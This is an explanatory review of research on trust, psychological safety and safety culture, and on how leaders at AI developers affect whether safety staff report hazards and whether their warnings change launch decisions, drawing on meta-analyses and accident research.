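# How leadership shapes trust and safety culture in AI developer organisations

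## What trust and safety culture mean, and how leaders are thought to affect them

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train advanced general-purpose AI models. They employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their own models. The staff's leaders partly determine whether they report what they find and whether anyone acts on it. Two older fields of research are relevant. Management scholars and psychologists have studied trust at work for decades, and engineers and social scientists who investigate accidents have studied safety culture. That term spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals.

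The large AI developers have broadly similar chains of command. A chief executive sets priorities and answers to a board of directors or, at Google DeepMind, to the parent company Alphabet. Research leaders, such as a chief scientist or a head of research, divide staff and computing power among projects. Different safety teams test new models for dangerous abilities, develop training methods meant to make models behave better, and monitor models in use. The testers write up their results, and senior executives then decide whether to release the model, often with advice from an internal review group. The person who finds a problem is therefore usually several steps removed in the chain of command from the person who decides on the launch.

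Suppose that a researcher on a testing team finds, four days before a launch, that the new model gives better help with a dangerous laboratory procedure than the previous model did. The result comes from a few runs and could be noise. Checking it properly would take a week, and a competitor has just released a strong model. She is under production pressure, which means that deadlines, costs or competitors make it harder to be cautious. If she reports the result or proposes a delay, she exercises safety voice, which is speaking up about a hazard or proposing a change that would make work safer. She also risks being wrong in front of the head of research.

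### Trust and the risk of speaking

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used account of trust in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A researcher who brings a shaky result to her manager is vulnerable in this sense, because the manager could order a check, do nothing about it, or hold it against her at her next performance review.

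Trust in this sense differs from predictability. When a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves. Trust also differs from cooperation, because people work smoothly with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A team may therefore meet its deadlines without quarrels even if its members do not trust one another.

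In the model, trust depends on three judgements about the other person: their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so staff may trust a chief executive to raise money but not to interpret a test report. Benevolence means wishing the truster well, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity means keeping one's word and acting on principles that others accept. An executive who openly puts profit above everything else is consistent, but employees who reject that principle will not credit the executive with integrity. People judge integrity by past conduct, reports from credible third parties and whether actions match words. Staff recruited with promises about safety can compare those promises with what their leaders do.

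An employee can judge a leader highly on one of these qualities and poorly on another. Mayer and colleagues suggest that an employee might not confess a mistake to a highly capable manager of known integrity who had no attachment to that employee, because the manager might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A well-meaning manager of little ability might not know whom to tell, and could do real harm. A newcomer can learn about a leader's integrity from colleagues within weeks, but evidence of benevolence takes longer to gather. In the model, integrity therefore has more influence early in a relationship and benevolence has more influence later. The model also includes "propensity", a person's general readiness to trust others.

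A person takes a risk only if their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive in that particular act. Perceived risk here means the possible gains and losses of the situation, not the relationship itself, which trust already covers. A researcher with the same trust in the same manager might therefore report a broken test script on Monday but say nothing on Thursday about a result that would delay a launch. This implies that leaders can get more warnings either by earning more trust or by making it less risky to speak up, for instance by protecting people who raise concerns.

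The manager's response then changes the judgements on which the researcher's trust was based. If the manager thanks her and orders the check, her opinion of the manager rises, and if the manager complains about the fuss, it falls. But employees stop blaming a middle manager for an apparent breach of principle once they learn that the order came from above. A strong system of controls can also keep trust from growing, because employees cannot tell whether a manager behaved well by choice. The 1995 article presents all this as theory for others to test, and it deals only with one person's trust in another.

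McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on judgements of a person's competence, reliability and record, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond and a sense of mutual care. To measure the first, respondents say whether a colleague approaches the job with professionalism; to measure the second, they say whether both people would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post. McAllister expected cognition-based trust to grow from a good track record, professional credentials and social similarity, and affect-based trust from frequent contact and from help that goes beyond the job. McAllister also argued that some cognition-based trust has to come first, because people tend to read a colleague's kindness as ingratiation until they have seen the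 colleague prove reliable.

Affect-based trust can persist after the evidence for it has gone. Once people have concluded that a colleague cares about them, they explain away that colleague's later lapses. A safety researcher who is fond of the head of research will find it easier to raise a half-formed worry, but will also be less likely to notice that the head of research has stopped keeping promises.

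McAllister's 194 managers and professionals rated peers from other departments, not their own bosses, so applying the model to leaders required separate evidence. The model also overlaps with that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) note in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* that other scholars have likened ability and integrity to cognition-based trust, and benevolence to affect-based trust, though Legood and her co-authors doubt that existing scales measure affect-based trust well. The remaining difference is that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat judgements of ability, integrity and benevolence as causes of a single attitude, while McAllister describes two forms of trust.

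Neither model specifies whom the researcher has to trust. It could be her direct manager, top management, or the company itself, including its rules, board and written commitments. Fulmer and Gelfand, in *At What Level (and in Whom) We Trust*, examined 375 papers from 2000 to 2011 and concluded that trust in different parties can have different causes and effects, since employees need different things from a coworker, a leader and an organisation. They also found that many published definitions of trust did not specify the trusted party. The researcher may be sure that her manager will listen but also that the chief executive will launch on schedule, in which case her warning reaches her manager and goes no further. In another company, she might admire the chief executive's public statements on safety but work for a manager who hates surprises. A survey question about "trust in leadership"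 would not distinguish between these cases.

### From a leader's choice to a changed decision

Research on workplace climate, team behaviour and accidents supplies different parts of a proposed causal chain, which can break at any step. Leaders choose between safety and some other goal. Staff infer from those choices what the company really values, and form expectations about what happens to people who raise concerns. They then speak up or keep quiet, and if they speak up, their warning may or may not change the decision.

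Leaders are thought to influence trust and safety culture first through their conduct. Much of the research on leaders uses the concept of transformational leadership, which means leading by example, vision, intellectual challenge and personal attention. Its safety-specific form applies the same methods to safety. For example, a head of research might ask to see the failed tests first and give time to the person who ran them. Conduct is stronger evidence of what a leader wants than speeches or policies are. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes organisations that declare health and safety to be key values but set up measures and rewards that promote the opposite.

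Griffin and Curcuruto give the common definition of safety climate: employees' shared perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) focus on employees' shared perception of how much priority their managers give to safety when it competes with speed or output. Researchers usually measure climate with surveys, which capture only what employees can report. Safety culture also includes deeper assumptions that employees may never put into words.

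Zohar (2019) gives examples of the questions that workers answer for themselves, such as whether someone got a reward for meeting a deadline despite breaking safety rules, or whether the production manager overlooks shortcuts that save money. Zohar treats the answers as estimates of expected utility, the value a person expects from an act after weighing its likely rewards and penalties. If the unsafe act has the higher expected utility, a rational worker takes the shortcut, regardless of the written policy. At an AI developer, the equivalent question might be whether the person promoted after the last launch was the one who shipped on time or the one who asked for another week.

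Staff learn little from a single incident, because a manager may have had special reasons for acting that way. They look for a pattern, and they learn as clearly from consistent neglect as from consistent care. In earlier work on army units, Zohar and Luria found that the share of a commander's decisions that favoured safety over the mission predicted how highly soldiers rated the safety climate. The consistency of those decisions predicted how closely the soldiers' ratings agreed.

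Zohar and Luria's 2005 study separated the climate of the whole organisation from the climate of each work group. The organisation's climate affected safe behaviour only through the group's climate, and groups within one company still differed from each other. Zohar and Luria explain this by the timing of consequences. Supervisors give praise, criticism and desirable assignments almost daily, while pay rises and formal reviews come late and uncertainly. A supervisor who tells workers to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind can therefore undo a sound company policy within one group. Detailed procedures narrowed the differences between groups because they left supervisors less discretion, though this effect was weaker. Research on new AI models involves little routine work that procedures could standardise, so by this reasoning teams in the same AI developer should differ widely.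 However, the study concerned safe conduct on the job, and employees need less courage to wear a harness than to question a launch date.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit errors or disagree without being punished. A researcher may believe that her company values safety and still expect trouble if she raises a doubt. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) illustrates the concept with two nurses from the same hospital. One explained that because the drugs were toxic and mistakes were serious, nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. The other said of mistakes, "You get put on trial!" Taking errors seriously could support openness on one ward, while people on another ward hid what they knew.

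Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, since members of a close-knit team may avoid challenging each other. She also distinguishes it from trust, which concerns what one person expects of another. Psychological safety is a climate that a team's members share, and it includes respect as well as trust. Popular use has since confused the term further, and Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) explain in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* that it does not mean niceness, getting one's way or job security. Executives can therefore overrule a researcher, or even close her team, without punishing her for speaking up.

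People need a reason to speak up as well as freedom from punishment. Edmondson proposed that they reveal errors when they expect no rejection and believe the team can do something useful with the information. In her study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Once she accounted for psychological safety, belief in the team's effectiveness made no separate difference. This last result may not carry over to AI developers, because Edmondson asked only about the team's own capacity. A researcher with a worrying result may doubt whether executives outside her team will use what she tells them.

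The last step depends on those executives. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from research on past disasters, and they distinguish being allowed to raise a concern from having power over the outcome. They argue that a warning changes a decision when the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of warning as decisive, instead of debating it each time. If the company has a written rule that a result above a certain level halts the launch until a second team repeats the test, the researcher only has to report a number. Without such a rule, she has four days to persuade people with other worries that a handful of test runs should outweigh the release date.

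Appointing an official critic does not ensure that dissent influences decisions. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the other participants saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, a few engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from determining the decision. Kroll and colleagues say that typical failings of AI companies include internal targets that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews without a veto, but they do not measure how common these failings are.

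Kroll and colleagues take their example of a working commitment from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have, known as its error budget, and engineers can delay new features when the service exceeds it. Leaders often keep the power to override the rule, but using it is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. The arrangement suits companies because outages lose them customers. Where caution runs against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, Kroll and colleagues expect the constraint to come from regulation.

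Colleagues also notice what happens after someone raises a warning. If executives launch on schedule without giving a reason, staff have further evidence of what those executives prioritise, and the next person with a doubtful result has less reason to mention it. If executives explain why the evidence didn't justify a delay, the same decision may do little damage to trust. Even a company that reports and handles warnings well depends on somebody noticing the hazard. Kroll and colleagues argue that people with different backgrounds and expertise notice different dangers, so a team can be candid about everything it sees and still miss a danger that none of its members thought to test for.

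### High reliability and normal accidents

Hope that culture can prevent disasters owes much to research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, sets out the five attributes that came from this work:

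- People are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses and take a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They resist simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to review one another's conclusions.
- A small group always keeps a detailed picture of how operations are going.
- Teams practise for surprises, including problems for which no procedure exists.
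- Authority follows expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

The last of these would let the researcher stop the launch herself, at least until someone had checked her result. Leaders matter here because they would have to give up some of their control and accept delays from false alarms.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any culture could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will fail however well people run them. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise his reasoning in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next. Centralising control reduces complexity but tightens coupling, and decentralising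 it does the opposite, so managers cannot remove both sources of danger.

Defenders of high reliability reply that an organisation can spread decisions among its operators while keeping shared goals and a shared culture. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may run reliably for years while daily practice drifts away from written procedure, partly because a clean record makes people complacent. Then an emergency requires close coordination that people have forgotten how to provide. Perrow may be right that an accident will happen eventually, but it may not happen within the system's lifetime. The weakness of this reconciliation is that, after an accident, defenders of high reliability can say the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable, so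 hardly any accident could count as evidence against their theory.

Perrow's argument applies more strongly to AI developers after a model's release than before it. A launch can usually wait a week, so leaders have more time to hear a warning and act on it than operators in a reactor control room do. A model already used by millions of people, or running inside other companies' software, leaves them much less time. Good leadership before release cannot make up for hazards that arise only when the model interacts with those users and systems.

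Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues argue that managers cannot simply install a safety culture, which is "not an instrument to be deployed". Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but whether the override stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. Their evidence is a synthesis of past disasters and includes no study of AI developers from the inside. They also set aside the hypothetical dangers of future AI that motivate many safety staff. Their argument is consistent with what Zohar and Luria say about declared and enacted policy. If a chief executive announces that everyone is free to challenge a launch, experienced staff will wait to see how the first person who tries is treated.

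## What surveys of ordinary workplaces find about trust in leaders

Psychologists have studied employees' trust in their leaders since about 1960, mostly through questionnaires in ordinary workplaces. Their results are relevant to two ideas from the theory: that trust makes people more willing to take risks for or with a leader, and that people trust a warm leader in a different way than a merely competent one.

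### How the studies work

In a typical study, a few hundred employees rate how far they agree with a handful of statements about their boss, and the researchers average each person's answers into a trust score. They get a second score from similar questions about, for example, job satisfaction, or from supervisors' ratings of each employee's work. The correlation between the two scores can range from −1 to +1. A correlation of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relationship, and +1 means the trust score predicts the other score exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one score that goes with differences on the other, so a correlation of 0.5 means that the scores share 25 per cent of their variance.

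A meta-analysis combines many such studies by averaging their correlations, giving larger samples more weight. The average usually comes with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how far chance in the choice of participants might have moved it.

Many also correct for unreliable measures. People misread statements or answer carelessly, and this random noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers estimate each scale's reliability, from 0 to 1, usually from how well the answers to its statements agree. They then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both scales have a reliability of 0.87, an observed correlation of 0.67 becomes 0.67 ÷ 0.87, or 0.77. The correction deals only with random noise. If employees who like their boss give generous answers to every question, both scores rise together, which inflates the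 correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

### What goes with trust in a leader

*Trust in Leadership* (Dirks and Ferrin, 2002) was the first meta-analysis of the subject, covering 106 samples and 27,103 people. Employees who trusted their leaders were more satisfied with their jobs (an uncorrected correlation of 0.51) and more committed to their organisation (0.49), and they thought less about quitting (−0.40). Trust was much more weakly related to what people did. It correlated at 0.16 with job performance, accounting for less than 3 per cent of the variance, and at between 0.11 and 0.22 with different kinds of voluntary helpful behaviour.

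Some of this gap comes from the method. For performance and voluntary behaviour, Dirks and Ferrin accepted only other people's ratings or objective records such as sales, while satisfaction and commitment scores came from the same employees who had rated the leader. They thought the gap was too large for the method to explain fully, since an employee's output also depends on ability and on how the work is organised.

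None of these outcomes involved reporting a danger or objecting to a decision. The closest was "civic virtue", taking a responsible part in the organisation's affairs, which had the weakest correlation with trust of all the outcomes, at 0.11. Trust also correlated with believing what the leader said (0.35) and with commitment to the leader's decisions (0.24), both of which could help or harm safety. A researcher who trusts her head of research may report a worrying result sooner, but she may also be too quick to accept an assurance that the result is noise.

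Employees do not trust their direct leaders and the company's senior leaders to the same degree. In six samples that measured both, trust in direct leaders correlated at 0.38 with trust in senior leaders, or about 14 per cent of shared variance, so a company cannot infer trust in its chief executive from trust in its team leaders. Dirks and Ferrin found that commitment to the organisation correlated more strongly with trust in senior leaders (0.57) than with trust in direct leaders (0.44). Job performance correlated at 0.17 with trust in direct leaders and at 0.00 with trust in senior leaders, though the second figure comes from only three samples.

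A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic examination of the association between vertical and horizontal trust* (Espinoza, Ríos-Leal and colleagues, 2025), found a correlation of 0.31, rather than zero, between employees' performance and their trust in top management or the organisation, across 32 samples. Much of the difference probably comes from how performance was measured. Dirks and Ferrin excluded studies in which employees rated their own performance or their team's, but Espinoza and colleagues did not. Espinoza and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.42, for trust in colleagues and direct supervisors, but that figure does not separate the two.

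De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and team performance*, combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a corrected correlation of 0.30 between members' trust in one another and their team's performance, equivalent to 9 per cent of the variance in performance. The relationship held after they allowed for the team's trust in its leader and its past performance, so neither fully explains it. It varied in strength with how much members depended on each other's work and how much they differed in skill and authority.

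### Fairness as a source of trust

Organisational psychologists distinguish between distributive fairness (who gets what), procedural fairness (how leaders reach decisions) and interactional fairness (how respectfully leaders treat people in the process). In Dirks and Ferrin's data, trust correlated at 0.50 with distributive fairness, 0.61 with procedural fairness and 0.65 with interactional fairness. The confidence interval for distributive fairness, 0.48 to 0.52, lies entirely below the other two intervals. If the same holds at an AI developer, a safety team that is refused computing power may still trust the executive who refused it, provided the executive heard the team's case properly and treated the team with respect.

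Employees seem to hold their immediate boss responsible for much of how fairly they are treated. Interactional fairness correlated at 0.77 with trust in direct leaders and 0.43 with trust in senior leaders. For having a say in decisions, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.23. Dirks and Ferrin suggest that people credit or blame whoever applies a procedure, even when someone more senior designed it. The head of a safety team who has to carry out an unfair allocation may therefore lose the team's trust over a decision someone else made.

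It is less clear why fair procedures should produce trust. They may show employees that the leader respects them, or that the leader is a person of principle. Procedural fairness should correlate more strongly with affect-based trust if respect is the main reason, and with cognition-based trust if principle is. Legood and colleagues found almost identical corrected correlations for the two kinds of trust, 0.69 and 0.70, which favours neither explanation.

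Employees with unmet expectations, such as a promised promotion that never came, tend to trust their leaders less. Dirks and Ferrin report a correlation of −0.40, though from only five samples. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, a meta-analysis of research on whether leaders do what they say, suggests that consistency helps performance by improving employees' attitudes and making the leader's communication clearer. At an AI developer, staff who have seen a leader keep a promise to delay a release would know that the leader means the next such promise.

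The length of the relationship with a leader had virtually no correlation with trust (−0.01), and a general readiness to trust others had only a small one (0.16). Leaders' behaviour appears to matter far more, and transformational leadership had the highest correlation of any proposed source of trust, at 0.72. But Dirks and Ferrin warn that a common questionnaire on transformational leadership includes a question about whether followers are ready to trust the leader's capacity to overcome obstacles. Because of that question, the scale will correlate with trust whatever the leader does.

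The fairness figures have a related weakness, because they measure how fair employees thought their leaders were. Employees who already trust a manager tend to see that manager's decisions as fair, so part of the correlation may arise because trust makes leaders seem fairer.

### One kind of trust or two

McAllister's distinction between cognition-based and affect-based trust has dominated this research. Of the 184 studies that Legood and colleagues reviewed, 86 per cent used McAllister's scale or a version of it. In their meta-analysis, they used the 106 studies that had measured both kinds of trust to test whether people's scores on the two scales differ and whether the scales predict different behaviour.

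Employees who rate their boss as competent and reliable usually report a caring relationship too. Across 61 studies and 14,819 people, these two kinds of trust in a leader correlate at 0.67 before correction and 0.77 after it. The corrected figure means that they share 59 per cent of their variance.

Affect-based and cognition-based trust seem to predict outcomes differently, but the confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so this is only weak support for the distinction between them. Affect-based trust in a leader has a corrected correlation of 0.39 with helping beyond the job description (15 per cent of variance shared), against 0.27 for cognition-based trust (7 per cent). Cognition-based trust has the stronger correlation with team performance, at 0.52 (27 per cent) against 0.41 (17 per cent), though that comparison includes trust in teammates as well as in leaders. Legood and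 colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for the uncorrected correlations.

| Outcome | Affect-based trust, uncorrected (95% interval) | Corrected | Cognition-based trust, uncorrected (95% interval) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping beyond the job description | 0.34 (0.27 to 0.41) | 0.39 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.30) | 0.27 |
| Performance of the job itself | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.24) | 0.22 |
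| Commitment to the organisation | 0.49 (0.43 to 0.56) | 0.56 | 0.41 (0.35 to 0.48) | 0.47 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.43) | 0.44 | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.39) | 0.41 |
| Team performance | 0.36 (0.26 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.45 (0.36 to 0.55) | 0.52 |

Because the confidence intervals overlap, Legood and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of trust do not differ significantly in their relationship with anything they examined. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a difference. For helping, the uncorrected gap is 0.11, and combining the two margins of error as if the samples were separate gives a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.21, which just excludes zero. The same method finds no difference for team performance. One narrow difference among the meta-analysis's nine comparisons is weak evidence for two kinds of trust, but the results do not prove that there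 is only one.

The questionnaire also has a problem, because experts often don't consider its affect-based statements affective. Legood and colleagues asked 31 experts, all with doctorates in organisational behaviour or psychology, to classify each statement in five trust scales as cognitive, affective or something else. Only 43 per cent of their judgements on McAllister's affect-based statements were "affective", while 23 per cent were "cognitive" and the remaining third were neither. Most of the experts, 25 of the 31, gave the label "affective" to the statement about both people feeling a loss if one of them moved. Three gave that label to the statement closest to safety voice, about being free to tell the person about difficulties at work, and 21 chose neither. Judgements on the cognition-based scale were more consistent with its label, with 74 per cent "cognitive".

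On this reading, the affect-based trust scale mostly measures what people think of a relationship, and the cognition-based scale measures what they think of a person. Those opinions would tend to go together, because the person is half of the relationship. Legood and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the scales, since the scores would still overlap too much if the scales were only renamed. They recommend treating trust as a single willingness to be vulnerable, which both thoughts and feelings can raise or lower. Moods and emotions, which the scales barely measure, need separate measures, and researchers have studied moods and emotions mainly through experiments.

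This leaves little support for the claim that warm leaders gain a separate kind of trust. Warmth may still earn a leader more trust, and a leader may need it. But high staff scores on "affective trust" mainly show that staff think well of their leader in general, and they give a company no good reason to expect staff to be especially willing to admit mistakes.

Defenders of the distinction can point to studies that tested whether people's answers fit one underlying dimension or two. Two such studies of trust in leaders found that two dimensions fitted better. In a study of teams, one dimension fitted better three weeks after the teams formed, but two fitted better five weeks later, as one would expect if people need time to learn who cares about them. Legood and colleagues accept these results but reply that they show only that the survey questions measure two things, which need not be thought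 and feeling.

The defenders' best evidence comes from Legood's own earlier work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Role of Trust in the Leadership-Performance Relationship* (Legood and colleagues, 2021) combined 185 studies and used only outcomes that someone other than the employee had rated. It compared eight leadership styles and found that ethical leadership and servant leadership, which puts followers' needs first, predicted trust beyond what transformational and transactional leadership did. Affective trust in the leader predicted performance and voluntary helpful behaviour more strongly than cognitive trust did.

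The high correlation between the two kinds of trust helps to explain how the same lead author could reach such different conclusions. When researchers put two overlapping scores into one prediction, the weight of each reflects only what it adds to the other. In the 2022 figures, helping behaviour has a correlation of 0.39 with affect-based trust and 0.27 with cognition-based trust, and the two kinds of trust have a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Affect-based trust therefore gets a weight of (0.39 − 0.77 × 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.77²), or about 0.45, while cognition-based trust gets about −0.07. The modest gap between 0.39 and 0.27 thus makes it look as if only affect-based trust matters. A small change in the sample could reverse that result, and individual studies do conflict in this way, with some finding that only affect-based trust goes with performance and others that only cognition-based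 trust does.

### Two routes from leader to team

Schaubroeck, Lam and Peng (2011), in *Cognition-Based and Affect-Based Trust as Mediators of Leader Behavior Influences*, studied how each kind of trust might affect a team, using 191 financial services teams in Hong Kong and the United States.

In their model, transformational leaders gain cognition-based trust, which raises the team's "potency", its members' shared belief that they can do their work well. Servant leaders gain affect-based trust, which raises psychological safety. Both potency and psychological safety improve team performance. Cognition-based trust also strengthens affect-based trust, and so contributes indirectly to psychological safety. Servant leadership explained 10 per cent of the variance in team performance beyond what transformational leadership explained.

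If the model is right, a brilliant head of research with an inspiring vision might produce a confident team, but how free its members felt to admit errors would depend more on whether they thought their leader cared about them. The model also implies that a kind leader whom the team considers incompetent will have trouble building psychological safety.

But Schaubroeck and colleagues' model needs the two kinds of trust to be separate, and they are so hard to tell apart that it is uncertain what each route contributes. The model also assumes an order of causes. Checking that the data fit this order doesn't rule out others, which may fit as well. In most of the few studies of how the two kinds affect each other, cognition-based trust comes first. However, in an experiment with business students who negotiated with each other, affect-based trust formed faster and influenced how they saw the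 rest of the negotiation. Finally, the outcome Schaubroeck and colleagues measured was team performance, and a financial services team can perform well even if nobody ever contradicts the boss.

### What the correlations leave open

When surveys correlate trust in a leader with an attitude, the same employee usually reports both. A person in a good mood, or one who agrees with most statements, will report a trustworthy boss, fair procedures and a satisfying job. Dirks and Ferrin found a corrected correlation of 0.85 between trust in a leader and satisfaction with that leader, and suspected that many people were giving the same overall judgement in both answers. Independent ratings remove this problem when the outcome is performance, but only the employee can report perceived fairness.

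Trust scores also reflect more than trust. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) objected in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* that what Dirks and Ferrin had counted as trust often mixed trust with judgements of the leader's ability, benevolence and integrity. When Colquitt and colleagues separated these in 132 samples, the judgements still helped to predict risk-taking and job performance after controlling for trust. In the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, the judgements affect behaviour by producing trust, so they must also affect it in some other way. Colquitt and colleagues found that emotional commitment was one candidate. An employee may take a risk for a leader partly out of attachment, without feeling any safer.

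Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether trust preceded success or followed it. In Kurt Dirks's study of American college basketball (2000), which Espinoza and colleagues include, trust in the coach correlated at 0.57 with the team's later results and at 0.60 with its earlier ones. Players evidently trusted coaches who had been winning. Trust still predicted later results after Dirks controlled for other influences, but a study without the earlier results would have greatly overestimated its effect. Similarly, staff at an AI developer whose models are selling well may trust its leaders' judgement on safety because of the company's commercial success.

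Experiments could settle more of this, but they made up only a small minority of the studies Dirks and Ferrin collected. Dirks and Ferrin recommend, as a model for further work, a field experiment by Mayer and Davis (1999), who studied how changes to a performance appraisal system could improve trust. Such an experiment changes what managers do instead of only recording what employees think of it, as a survey does.

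An average across workplaces may also be a poor guide to any one of them. Espinoza and colleagues calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study would probably fall. The average correlation between trust in top management and job performance was 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.66, and there were signs that journals had published too few weak results. The average correlation of voluntary helpful behaviour with trust in colleagues and supervisors was 0.46, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.88. A survey inside a single AI developer could therefore find a strong relationship, none or a negative one without contradicting the earlier research.

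## How leaders' emotions affect what teams say and do

Scales of affect-based trust mostly measure what employees think of a relationship, so they provide little evidence of how a leader's moods and emotions affect a team. Legood and colleagues suggest that feelings unrelated to the trusted person, such as an employee's good mood, can also alter trust. Psychologists have studied such effects mostly in laboratories, where they can change a leader's mood or expression and keep everything else the same.

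### Mood, display, presence and charisma

People who recommend "emotional leadership" may mean any of four things, including the leader's own mood and the emotion the leader shows through face, voice and posture. These two can differ, since managers sometimes fake anger to make subordinates act.

Affective presence is a person's tendency to make different people feel similar ways, good or bad, regardless of the person's own feelings. An anxious head of research may still reassure everyone she talks to. The idea comes from a study of MBA students' work groups, in which some people consistently left their teammates enthusiastic or stressed.

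Charismatic leadership is a style in which leaders form strong emotional ties with their followers, usually through expressive speech and an inspiring vision. Researchers often measure charisma with part of a questionnaire on transformational leadership, so results about the two overlap.

A company that wants more warnings from its safety staff could help managers learn to control the emotions they display, if those are what matter. If affective presence matters instead, the company would have to consider it when choosing managers, because it is supposed to be a stable trait.

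### How a leader's emotion reaches a team

One proposed mechanism is emotional contagion. People mimic the expressions, voices and movements of those around them, mostly without noticing, and come to feel similar emotions. A manager's tension can spread to a testing team this way even if nobody on the team knows what caused it.

In the other mechanism, followers think about a leader's emotion and treat it as information about the situation, especially their own work. They take anger as a sign that the work is not good enough, and happiness as a sign that it is going well and they can carry on. The psychologist Gerben van Kleef combined the two mechanisms in a model called "emotions as social information". In this model, a leader's display of emotion changes how followers feel, how much they like the leader, and what they conclude about their performance. Van Knippenberg and van Kleef reviewed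 the research in *Leadership and Affect* (2016) and concluded that both mechanisms are needed to explain the findings.

The two mechanisms can push a team in opposite directions. A cheerful manager puts people in a mood to cooperate but also gives them a reason to think nothing needs fixing. It can also be unclear what a manager's emotion is about. When a manager frowns at a bad test result, the researcher who brought it may conclude that the result is serious, or that she is in trouble for bringing it.

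### Experiments on leaders' moods and displays

Sy, Côté and Saavedra (2005), in *The contagious leader*, used video clips to put some leaders in a good mood and others in a bad one, then had each lead a group. The 189 participants were students. Members of groups with a cheerful leader ended up in better moods than those with a gloomy leader. Groups with a cheerful leader also coordinated better but made less effort.

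Both results could matter to a team testing a model before launch. If testers behave as the students did, a leader's good mood would help them coordinate but make them less likely to put in the effort of repeating a doubtful test.

Moods also spread between colleagues. In *The Ripple Effect*, Barsade (2002) had a trained actor join groups in a simulated managerial decision-making exercise, pose as an ordinary member, and act out different moods. The other members' moods shifted towards the actor's, and groups whose mood became more pleasant cooperated more and had less conflict. A leader's mood may therefore spread through colleagues to people who rarely meet the leader.

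Barsade cites research outside the laboratory on teams of nurses and accountants. Teammates' moods were related even after the researchers controlled for shared problems at work, which could also make colleagues feel alike. Another study, of 70 work groups, found that moods converged more in groups with stable membership and interdependent tasks, which many research teams also have.

Leaders' moods and displays of emotion have a modest effect on average. In *Leadership and the contagion of affective phenomena*, Clarkson, Wagstaff and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and listed eight estimates of how much of the difference in followers' positive feelings is accounted for by leaders' positive feelings or displays. The estimates range from 1 to 47 per cent. The review gives their average as 28 per cent, but the listed figures average 14 per cent, which also fits the review's own significance test.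 Two-thirds of the 25 studies were experiments, and none of these changed a leader's mood or behaviour for longer than a day.

Two of the experiments that Clarkson and colleagues reviewed found that bad moods spread more easily than good ones, but Barsade found no difference.

### When anger works better than happiness

*Searing sentiment or cold calculation?* (Van Kleef, Homan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether teams perform better with an angry leader or a happy one. The researchers expected the answer to depend on team members' epistemic motivation, the desire to understand a situation thoroughly. They predicted that people with high epistemic motivation would consider what the leader's emotion meant, while those with little would simply react to it.

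The researchers randomly assigned 140 master's students to 35 teams of four. Each team played a computer game in which members had to defend an airspace together, using vehicles with different abilities. After the training session, a leader appeared on a screen to comment on the team's performance. The students thought the broadcast was live, but it was a recording of an actor. Eighteen teams saw him speak angrily and 17 saw him speak happily. His words were the same in both versions, except that he ended by saying he was "really angry" or "really happy". The teams then played for 30 minutes.

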